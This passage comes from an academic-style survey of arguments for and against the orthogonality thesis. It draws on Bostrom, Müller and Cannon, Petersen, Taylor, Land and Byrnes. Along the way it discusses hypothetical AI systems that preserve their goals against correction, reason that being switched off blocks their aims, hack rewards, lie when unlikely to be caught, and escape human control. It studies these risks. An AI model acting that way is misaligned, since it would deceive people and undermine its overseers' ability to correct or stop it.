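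The man can still serve his aims well, which is all that instrumental rationality requires. A richer standard also requires aims to respond to good reasons, and his do not. Bostrom's argument leaves open that a superintelligence could be as unreasonable about paperclips as the man is about Tuesdays.

Some moral realists think the orthogonality thesis divides reason artificially, and that a mind that reasons well about everything else would also reason well about what to want. To take over the world, a superintelligence would have to learn mathematics, and nobody can see or touch numbers or moral facts. The ability to discover truths about numbers should also let it discover that agony is as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day, and that happiness is worth more than paperclips. We can imagine a superintelligence that misses these moral truths, but we can also imagine a genius who rejects evolution,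 and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that. People have also reasoned their way out of attitudes that evolution gave them, and a machine might do the same with attitudes its training gave it.

This is a fair warning against treating whatever we can imagine as likely. But the comparison with mathematics fails, because a machine with false beliefs about arithmetic or evolution would make bad predictions, and experience could correct it. The Tuesday man predicts the pain exactly and books the operation anyway, so experience can't correct him. Parfit meant his case to show that a preference can be irrational without any mistake about the facts, and it couldn't show that if more knowledge would cure him.

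Realists can say that grasping reasons is part of being intelligent. They may define the word that way, but they still have to show that a machine good enough at prediction and planning to be dangerous would also grasp reasons.

### Could it question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this double use of the word their main complaint. The standard case for existential risk joins a prediction, that superintelligent AI is realistic and would escape human control, to the orthogonality thesis. Their objection runs as follows:

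1. The prediction is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater.
2. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.
3. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given.
4. So no single kind of intelligence makes both the prediction and the thesis true, and the case for existential risk fails.

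Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may see that it's better to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program that knows only the chessboard is like the soldier, and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things beyond the game, as a general would, and realise that it needs electricity. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise only things like that. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Believers in the risk expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to expect the first thought and rule out the second.

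Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider both. But it could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it would reject that idea because it is intelligent. If "matters more" means "matters more to me", a machine that wants only to win at Go will correctly conclude that nothing matters more than winning. If it means "matters more objectively", the machine may agree that other things matter more but not care, unless moral facts can motivate it.

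He then imagines a paperclip maximizer wondering whether it should care about preserving ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips. It will therefore follow this rule, where 𝔼 stands for the expected number:

$$\text{keep the goal if}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{keep}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{switch}]$$

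A paperclip maximizer keeps its goal because a machine devoted to ecosystems won't make many paperclips. This is the argument for goal preservation, one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. In Dung's example, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to let that desire change, because they might otherwise end up playing for the other side.

The same rule can also tell the machine to switch. Suppose that a more powerful AI captures the maximizer and reads its code. It promises to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer compares 10^17 with roughly zero and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that on one controversial theory of decision-making it would refuse, as a way of making itself immune to blackmail.)

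So the ability to reconsider a goal doesn't provide a motive to drop it. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because it doesn't require the machine's thinking to stop at a particular point. The machine can think about ethics indefinitely, and may even get the answers right, without wanting anything new.

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible. If moral facts could motivate any mind that learned them, a maximizer that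 learned them would not keep its original goal. The dispute began over the word "intelligence", but it depends on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people change their aims after reflection. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Or humans may differ from machines in this respect. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims because they don't know clearly what they want, whereas the maximizer does know. These are guesses, and humans are the only example of general intelligence available to Müller and Cannon. But the example shows only that some intelligent minds revise their goals, which the orthogonality thesis allows. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great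 damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Is it a mistake to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a different argument against goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but argue that giving the goal up is not an instrumental mistake. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, so an agent that has abandoned a goal is no longer required to pursue it.

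A critic in an online discussion of the paper tests this on a painter called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. She doesn't press it. On the first day she paints as she should, and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall, so by the paper's reasoning she is never irrational. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly makes sure she won't get one.

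Another comment in the discussion helps to show why the two sides disagree. It describes two ways an agent might value the future. In the formulas below, *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*ₜ is whatever the agent values at that time, and *V*₀ is what it values now:

$$\text{by its present goal:}\quad \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{by its goal at the time:}\quad \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

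Suppose that a finished blue wall on the second day is worth 1 to Marian and an unfinished one 0. If she judges by her present goal, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, so she presses. If she judges by the goal she will have at the time, losing her present goal does not count as a loss, and she could even do well by coming to prefer half-painted walls. An agent that judged this way would want to swap every hard goal for an easy one.

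One author replies that the paper assumes neither formula and claims only that giving up a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied. The critic seems to be right about agents that plan ahead, because planning means acting now for the sake of what one wants now. But the author also reasonably argues that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI keep its goals. It may well keep them for other reasons, such as being built to judge the future by its present values.

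### Working out what a paperclip is

Goal preservation assumes that the machine knows what its goal is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that it would, even in the case of paperclips. Do staples count? What about clips 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold any paper? Do ordinary clips still count if the machine has already turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more clips? No programmer could answer all these questions in advance, and Petersen builds an argument on that:

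1. Designers can't fully specify a complex goal, so a superintelligence would have to work out what its goal amounts to.
2. It would do so by reasoning for coherence, which means looking for the version of the goal that fits best with its other aims and its beliefs.
3. A coherent agent takes account of the goals of its future selves. For software, there is no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant, or between the agent and the people who made it.
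4. So it would take account of its makers' goals and, by the same reasoning, of everyone's.
5. Reasoning for coherence among everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

The first step faces an old puzzle, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that coherence can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal. He gives the example of Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer above money. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness, "happiness" was too vague to guide him, and in finding a better means to it he was also finding out what he wanted.

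Bostrom discusses a design that would reason in roughly this way. Instead of having one utility function, it considers many, and values each possible world *w* by averaging over them according to how likely each is to be the right one:

$$\text{value}(w) = \sum_{U} P(U \text{ is right} \mid w)\; U(w)$$

Suppose the machine is 70% sure that only usable clips count and 30% sure that anything clip-shaped does. A plan to make 1,000 usable clips is worth 1,000 either way. A plan to make 10,000 microscopic ones is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000, so the machine makes the useless ones. It will keep preferring them until its confidence in the looser reading falls below 10%. Whether that happens depends on the machine's test for which utility function is right, and with a bad test it could reason coherently to a bad goal. Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify such a test in detail.

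Petersen extends his argument from one agent's goals to everyone's by returning to the man who ignores future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman with the same indifference, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that her goals change twice a week, which makes her instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own principle of goal preservation. If so, the instrumental standard of rationality is harder to separate from the richer one than Bostrom thinks.

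Hortense's problem, though, is that she keeps changing her mind, which an agent with a steady love of paperclips wouldn't do. Street was in fact defending the indifference. She also described someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but, because of an odd evolutionary history, isn't troubled by it. That person could schedule any number of Tuesday operations without inner conflict.

The move from future selves to other people is harder to accept. Petersen borrows Bostrom's idea that advanced software agents might best be grouped into "teleological threads", held together by shared values rather than by a body or memories. But if shared values make a thread, people who don't want to become paperclips are not part of the maximizer's thread. Petersen answers that a machine still working out its goal can't yet tell where its own thread ends. This is ingenious, but someone can be clearly outside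 a thread whose exact boundary is uncertain, and a person begging the machine to stop would seem to be. Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximize suffering.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Five independent steps that were each 80% likely would give roughly the same figure (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). He also allows for an important exception, which is that designers might completely specify a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. If that were enough to get a superintelligence started, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument relies on a view of what ethical reasoning is, but the steps most open to doubt are about engineering, specifically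 whether designers will give machines goals that need interpreting and how the machines will interpret them.

### Learning to be good by learning from others

Petersen's machine has to study what people want because its own goal is unclear. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, thinks that any generally intelligent learner may have to do so. His argument is about what is likely, and he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral:

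1. Becoming generally intelligent involves learning what others know, want and intend, and being disposed to trust and cooperate with them.
2. Responding well to ethical matters depends on the same capacities.
3. So a system with high general intelligence may well be ethically responsive too, and removing that responsiveness could seriously damage the rest of its intelligence.

Much of his evidence comes from small children. A baby who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they worked would never learn anything, because she would need her eyes to get the proof. She has to start by trusting her eyes and the people around her, and become more selective later. By their second year, children will try to help an adult who is struggling with a task, even a stranger, without being promised a reward. At three or four they question rules that strike them as harmful or unfair, even rules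 set by someone in authority. They seem to work much of this out for themselves, as they do with language.

Brain imaging fits the idea, though Railton says it's too early for a definite picture. Ethical judgement appears to rely on a general-purpose network of brain regions that people also use for remembering, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking. He mentions in passing that psychopaths tend to have wider problems with attention and planning. He grants that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but doubts that a society of them could build up much knowledge. Similarly, he says self-driving cars that share their data would learn far more about driving safely than cars that each use it for their own advantage.

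Dung replies that Railton's claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. Dung also argues that skill at moral reasoning doesn't bring moral motivation. The first reply is correct, but it doesn't address what is likely. The second is less effective against Railton than it was against Müller and Cannon. Railton uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean responding appropriately as well as noticing, and if minds can't learn much without a disposition to cooperate, those that have learned a lot will already have some moral motivation. Dung thinks a successful objection to orthogonality would have to show that certain abilities require certain goals, and Railton's account of infancy comes closer to showing this than Dung allows.

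This argument is less convincing for machines. A baby needs the goodwill of the people she learns from, but a system that learns from recorded text can benefit from the writers' honesty without earning it. Copies of one system could share everything with each other, like the cars, and cooperate with nobody else. Railton describes empathy in a machine as including giving "intrinsic weight" to other people's goals, but a machine could predict people without doing that. He also hopes that people could negotiate with advanced AI as they do with governments and companies, with each side accepting limits in return for shared benefits, but that works only while the AI has something to gain from people.

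Dung's positive evidence for orthogonality comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and the system learns to maximize it. The reward can be pointless. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could, broad ability would indirectly limit the goals a system could have. Researchers can test this, unlike the existence of moral facts, by training systems with different rewards and comparing how broadly capable they become.

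Häggström, developing a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, describes several possibilities for where an agent's final goal could settle if it changes over time. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If moral facts motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind, it could settle only on the goal that the true morality prescribes. There could also be a limited number of stable goals, or there could be none, and the agent's goal would keep changing forever. If the number is limited, developers couldn't give a superintelligence any goal they liked and expect it to last. They would have to find out which stable goals were good, and start the system close enough to one of them for it to end up there.

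## Arguments that goals change as intelligence grows

Even if there are no moral facts for a superintelligence to discover, its goals might change as it learns. New knowledge can undermine the concepts that a goal relies on, and competition can eliminate agents whose goals hold them back. People who argue this way mostly accept that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but they doubt that a mind could become vastly more intelligent while its goals stayed exactly the same.

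### Whether beliefs and values come apart

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making every agent's goals the same. Her reason is that agents don't divide cleanly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. She calls her view the obliqueness thesis, to contrast it with two views she rejects. The first is that goals are orthogonal to intelligence, so a mind can move up the intelligence axis of Bostrom's graph without any effect on its goals. The second is that they are diagonal, which would mean that all minds approach the same goals as they become more intelligent.

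She mainly argues against strong orthogonality, which she reads as the claim that an agent's code is as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, give or take a constant. If so, changing the agent's goal from making paperclips to making staples changes the length of its code only by the difference in length between the two goal descriptions.

Taylor objects that an agent's goal can reuse parts of its mind. Suppose that two goals each take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but a mind's machinery for doing mathematics already contains 600 bits of one of them. The agent with that goal is then 600 bits shorter than the agent with the other, so some pairings of intelligence and goal are more natural than others. But reuse only reduces the code that certain goals add. If a planner can take any goal as an input, a paperclip maximizer never needs much more code than its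 intelligence and its goal would take separately. Reuse therefore matters more for claims about what a superintelligence would be like by default, because people may be more likely to stumble on the shorter designs.

Her deeper doubt is whether realistic minds contain a planner of that kind, partly because complete consistency takes more computation than any limited mind can manage. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader could keep swapping drinks with them until they had no money left. A highly intelligent agent would avoid this trap. Simple agents will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences and very intelligent ones nearly consistent preferences, so intelligence and goals are related. This is a good point about the form of an agent's goals, but it hardly restricts their content, since an agent can want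 paperclips as consistently as staples.

Taylor also argues that a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values. For example, two people deciding whether to carry an umbrella will make the same choice if one thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the other thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain.

| | Chance of rain | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry | Expected value |
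|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, carries umbrella | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| First person, leaves it | 1/2 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second person, carries umbrella | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second person, leaves it | 2/3 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

Both carry the umbrella, and they will agree about every other choice too. If *P* is the first person's probability for a state of the world *w*, *U* is the value they put on an outcome there, and *k* is any positive number that may differ between states, then

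$$\big[k(w)\,P(w)\big] \times \left[\frac{U(w)}{k(w)}\right] = P(w)\,U(w)$$

The second person's probabilities are the first person's multiplied by *k* and rescaled to add up to 1. Even showing both people a weather forecast wouldn't help an observer tell them apart, because both would revise their odds by the same factor. Taylor reasons that beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, so if nobody can separate an agent's beliefs from its values, its values probably depend on intelligence too. She rightly considers this weaker than the argument from consistency. It shows that an observer can't separate beliefs from values by watching an agent's choices, but a programmer who wrote the agent's goal into a separate file would know where it was.

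Her best model of an oblique mind is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Many small programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets when it can. Some statements can't be proved or disproved, so the prover never settles the bets on them. Two such systems could assign different probabilities to these statements forever, though each would keep adjusting its estimates to fit whatever else it learned. If values behave like those estimates, thinking will change them without leading all thinkers to the same values.

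Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which is almost diagonal, but admits that she isn't sure what question she is answering. Her arguments make it plausible that goals change as intelligence grows, but they give little indication of how much, and nothing in them supports such a small angle.

### A corridor with an extra cell

Her most concrete argument is about ontology shifts, changes in the basic categories an agent uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, and its new model of the world may not include atoms. It has to work out what its old goal means in the new model before it can make plans.

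De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The proposed solution is a map, φ, from the new cells to the old ones. For each new cell *s*, the map gives the probability that it corresponds to each old cell *o*. The value of a new cell is then the average value of the old cells it might correspond to:

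$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\; U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To find the map, de Blanc's program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other. If the agent translates its position into the old corridor, takes a step there and translates back, it should end up roughly where a step in the new corridor would have taken it. The program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total mismatch.

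The ten runs got stuck on several different answers. The best one matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. The new middle cell was 0.503 old cell 2 and 0.496 old cell 3. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc also mentions a somewhat implausible reading in which the agent could stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it had thought.

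That second reading is easy to dismiss when the goal is the end of the corridor, because the agent can see the end. Other goals are harder to interpret, such as standing in old cell 3. That cell was both the third from the left and the second from the right, but in the new corridor those are different cells.

| Way of translating "stand in old cell 3" | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
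|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count from the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| De Blanc's map | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that counts from the left will walk to cell 3, and the others will walk to cell 4. They all know everything about the corridor, so more intelligence wouldn't settle which is right. De Blanc's program picks an answer only because its designer chose a particular measure of mismatch, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is also far too slow for large models.

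Taylor concludes that intelligence affects goals by changing an agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to understand the world. She suspects that there is no satisfactory general way to translate goals from one ontology to another, and suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about only at roughly human levels of intelligence.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a partial answer. It considers two agents that predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and proves which conditions guarantee that one agent's variables are a function of the other's. The result survives small errors in those conditions, so some concepts do carry over. But the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and an agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better, as the five-cell corridor does. The theorem also doesn't establish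 that "paperclip" or "happiness" meets the conditions.

Everyday experience also suggests that many goals survive ontology shifts. Physics students learn that solid objects are very different from what they had supposed, and go on wanting the same food, friends and music. Losing a belief in God can change a person's aims much more, because many of those aims referred to God. A shift seems to matter more when the goal used the concepts that changed. An agent that wants to preserve its goal also has a reason to translate it carefully into its new concepts. Ontology shifts are therefore a problem for strong orthogonality, since some goals need more translation than others, but they don't push every agent toward the same goals.

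### Land's diagonal

The philosopher Nick Land thinks goals change in a particular direction, towards more intelligence. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his objection that the orthogonality thesis makes values "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. Land points out that even believers in the thesis accept that advanced minds will share certain drives. These are largely the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described earlier.

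Bostrom treats these drives as means to whatever else the agent wants, but Land treats them as the only final goals that matter. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means. Curiosity is a plausible example, since it presumably helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, and people now study distant galaxies just to satisfy it. Because becoming more intelligent helps with nearly everything, Land expects it to become the dominant goal.

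Land also adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want anyone to be killed. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would mean trusting something more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and that this is self-defeating because any case for refusing has to rely on thinking.

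But Gandhi can rely on thinking without taking every risk to get more of it. He could look for a safer pill or study the question longer first. A paperclip maximizer would take the pill only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

The same reply applies to the drives. An agent has to want to think in order to become intelligent, but it can want to think because thinking will help it make paperclips. It could spend millions of years improving itself and gathering resources before it starts making paperclips. Taylor, who has some sympathy with Land, expects a paperclip maximizer and an AI devoted to human values to agree for a very long time about most of what to do, but to disagree about what the resources are ultimately for, which is what the orthogonality thesis is about.

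### Whether simple goals lose the competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's idea into a prediction that, among agents competing and improving themselves in complicated environments, those that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to beat those with simple, fixed goals.

The reason is that a simple goal takes effort to keep. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between its best physical theories and the human-scale idea of a bent piece of wire. It has to go on caring about paperclips after it learns that it does so only because of an accident of training, and it has to reject improvements to itself that would change its motives. It must also fend off rivals that don't have to do any of this.

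A small cost can matter a great deal if competition goes on for long enough. Christiano's 5% handicap hardly changed the odds in a single race between two projects. But suppose that one agent's resources grow by 10% per round and another's by 9%, because the second spends a little on looking after its goal. If they start equal, the ratio between them after *n* rounds is

$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.09}\right)^{n}$$

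which is about 2.5 after 100 rounds and more than 9,000 after 1,000.

The essay doesn't estimate the size of this disadvantage, though, and it could be close to zero. A patient paperclip maximizer could behave just like its rivals while the competition lasts, and its only extra work would be remembering its goal. The essay replies that an agent's motives also have to survive reflection and changes of ontology, not just produce the right behaviour for a while. That is fair, but the argument then depends on simple goals being fragile, which competition alone doesn't show. An agent that values intelligence also faces a similar problem, because it has to decide whether "intelligence" means faster proofs, better predictions or a wider range of skills, and new discoveries could overturn its answer.

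Humans are the essay's main example of goals that develop as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the wish for status has led to rockets and to people ruining their lives over chess. But the essay concedes that humans "remain embarrassingly mammalian", and that the species that built the Large Hadron Collider also built Las Vegas. These examples suggest that goals become more varied as minds become more capable, not that everyone ends up wanting intelligence.

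Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that software could copy itself much faster than ants breed. Competition among such software might favour huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents over a few brilliant ones. The author answers that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This reply works if the question is who would control the future, but selection favours whatever lasts and spreads, as ants have done without being in control.

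The essay takes more seriously the objection that a system with a stupid goal might only have to win once, because if it got far enough ahead, it could suppress all its rivals for good. The essay replies that staying in control would be very hard. The system would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, so it would always need intelligence. That seems right, but a system can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, and one with no rivals can survive some inefficiency. The essay also calls it odd that a system clever enough to conquer everything would never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the system could notice and not mind, just as few people love their children less for knowing that evolution gave them that love.

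The essay lists results that would count against its view, including self-modifying systems that protect whatever goals they started with, and people or AIs whose narrow goals survive reflection. It also accepts that the view would be much less comforting if a dominant system locked in a simple goal before competition could act, even if the view remained true in the long run. This is a large concession, because anyone worried about the first superintelligence is worried about exactly that case.

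### Values that decide what deserves attention

All these arguments concern what happens to a mind that already has some goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that in living things intelligence depended on values from the beginning. An animal that relied on natural selection alone to correct its mistakes would die, so animals evolved internal substitutes for it, which the paper calls "vicarious selectors". For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More advanced animals can imagine the pain of walking into a thorn bush and go round it. Humans have many of these mechanisms, which work at different levels and often conflict, and no single score combines them all.

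According to the paper, values also make intelligence possible, by guiding attention to what is worth thinking about. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could check them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than either. The difficulty of knowing what to ignore is called the frame problem. The paper argues that a mind with a single goal and no other values to guide its attention would face this problem in full. A paperclip maximizer that tried to remove every obstacle would replace wood with metal because of termites, then metal with concrete because of rust, and then face crumbling concrete.

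A mind needs some guide to what is relevant, but that guide can serve a narrow goal. Chess has the same explosion of possibilities, and Deep Blue beat the world champion by scoring positions on how promising they looked for winning. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn what tends to matter for making paperclips, and it would only have to remove enough obstacles to succeed. Even if evolution could only have produced intelligence together with many competing values, engineers don't have to repeat evolution's history.

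The paper itself stresses how different that history is. It says today's AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, because nothing in their development selected for one. It also predicts that language models will give ethical answers by default, because they learned from texts whose authors mostly wrote what their readers would find acceptable.

This is the only hopeful prediction about human interests in any of these arguments, and it depends on human writing rather than on intelligence. Taylor says that obliqueness doesn't mean a superintelligence would be good. Land welcomes the prospect of machines escaping human control, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* allows that a superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says that natural selection promotes selfishness, so an AI that got its values by competing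 to survive would be more dangerous than one that learned them from books.

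## Arguments about which kind of mind training would produce

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is true if a programmer has to write the goal down, because a rule that rewards digits of pi takes a few lines of code, while nobody has managed to write down everything people care about.

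Today's developers mostly train their systems instead of writing goals into them. They start with a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers, and use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to improve the network's score. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Any goals the finished system has are a by-product of this process.

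Learning from examples undermines Bostrom's ranking. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI, compares values with faces. Someone who lists human values from memory may leave out the dislike of boredom, just as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. A machine that followed the list might repeat one perfect moment forever. But networks that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace thinks machines could learn values equally well, and that the values they learned might differ from ours no more than one person's values differ from another's.

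A machine can learn something complicated that nobody can describe, but it won't necessarily care about what it has learned. A network can draw excellent faces, for example, without wanting faces to exist. Machine learning therefore removes Bostrom's reason for expecting simple goals, but it doesn't by itself provide a reason to expect human ones.

### Searching for results or copying people

A machine that could start a company and run it for years would not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the ones that work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks there are only two explanations that work in practice. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues as follows:

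1. A capable machine either searches for actions that bring about some outcome, or copies what skilled people would do.
2. Search is ruthless by default, because it picks whatever action scores best.
3. Copying is not, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless.
4. Copying can't take a machine far beyond what people already know, so only search can produce a superintelligence.
5. A superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

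By "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it pays, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. Search can produce this even from a kind-sounding goal. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "make it as likely as possible that the human is happy", and one way to do that is to drug the human by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose a lie gains an agent 10 points and getting caught costs it 100:

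$$\text{5\% chance of getting caught: } 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = +5 \qquad \text{20\% chance: } 10 - 0.20 \times 100 = -10$$

Byrnes argues that an agent that maximizes points will learn to lie when people are unlikely to notice. He says anyone who built reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant will recognize the pattern. He grants that humans also search for ways to get what they want, and that most of them aren't ruthless. He attributes this to the social instincts evolution gave us, and says nobody yet knows how to give a machine an equivalent.

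The first step is the easiest to attack, because a system can both learn from people and search. A language model that has learned from people and then learns from rewards is searching, but it starts from human habits. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a hospital planner of this kind. A language model proposes plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model would suggest blackmail only once in a billion plans, a search through a thousand plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of considering it.

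A much wider search would include blackmail among its options. Belrose and Pope think the search still wouldn't select it, because the second network learned from ordinary hospital records and would give its highest scores to a silly plan, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that search always leads to scheming. It is less reassuring about a system that learns from real-world outcomes, because that system would find out which plans prevent lawsuits.

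Byrnes defends the fourth step with a thought experiment. Humans invented language, science and industry without anyone teaching them how. He asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would found new sciences and then further sciences on top of those. In February 2026, he thought this was impossible for language models as he knew them. A new theorem in an existing field wouldn't prove him wrong, because the test is whether the models can keep founding new sciences indefinitely without human help.

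He doubts that written notes would be enough for the models. If people who had never seen linear algebra tried to invent it in one-hour shifts, leaving notes for whoever came next, he expects they would fail, because it takes longer than an hour to absorb the ideas well enough to add to them. The models would have to keep changing their own networks as they learned. Mistakes would pile up without some way to select which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a measure of success could do this. The models would then be searching for whatever did well on that measure.

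Meanwhile, the human text they started from would matter less and less. If each round of new learning is as large as the original training, the share that comes from humans after *n* rounds is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

which is 10% after 9 rounds and 1% after 99. A commenter replies that developers could include some training in good character in every round. If it made up a tenth of each round, its share of the whole would rise towards a tenth instead of shrinking towards nothing. Whether a tenth would be enough is unclear, since how strongly training affects a system depends on more than its quantity.

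Another commenter asks why a machine couldn't copy the way people invent things, along with the social instincts that keep most inventors decent. Byrnes answers that a model which read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented. This is the weakest part of his case, because he offers little direct evidence for his prediction about what language models can't learn. The same commenter points out that developers are increasingly using reinforcement learning, so the papers Byrnes cites to show that these models get their abilities from copying may soon be out of date.

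If that trend continues, it may support his conclusion but weaken his description of today's models. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, but says this hardly matters. He thinks that modifying language models until they can go far beyond human knowledge would also make them ruthless.

### Complex goals that nobody intended

Yudkowsky and Soares are as pessimistic as Byrnes, but they worry about what goals a machine will have rather than how it will pursue them. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that the only preferences gradient descent makes especially easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". They add that this point is separate from the orthogonality thesis. It also differs from Bostrom's remark, since the goals they expect are not simple.

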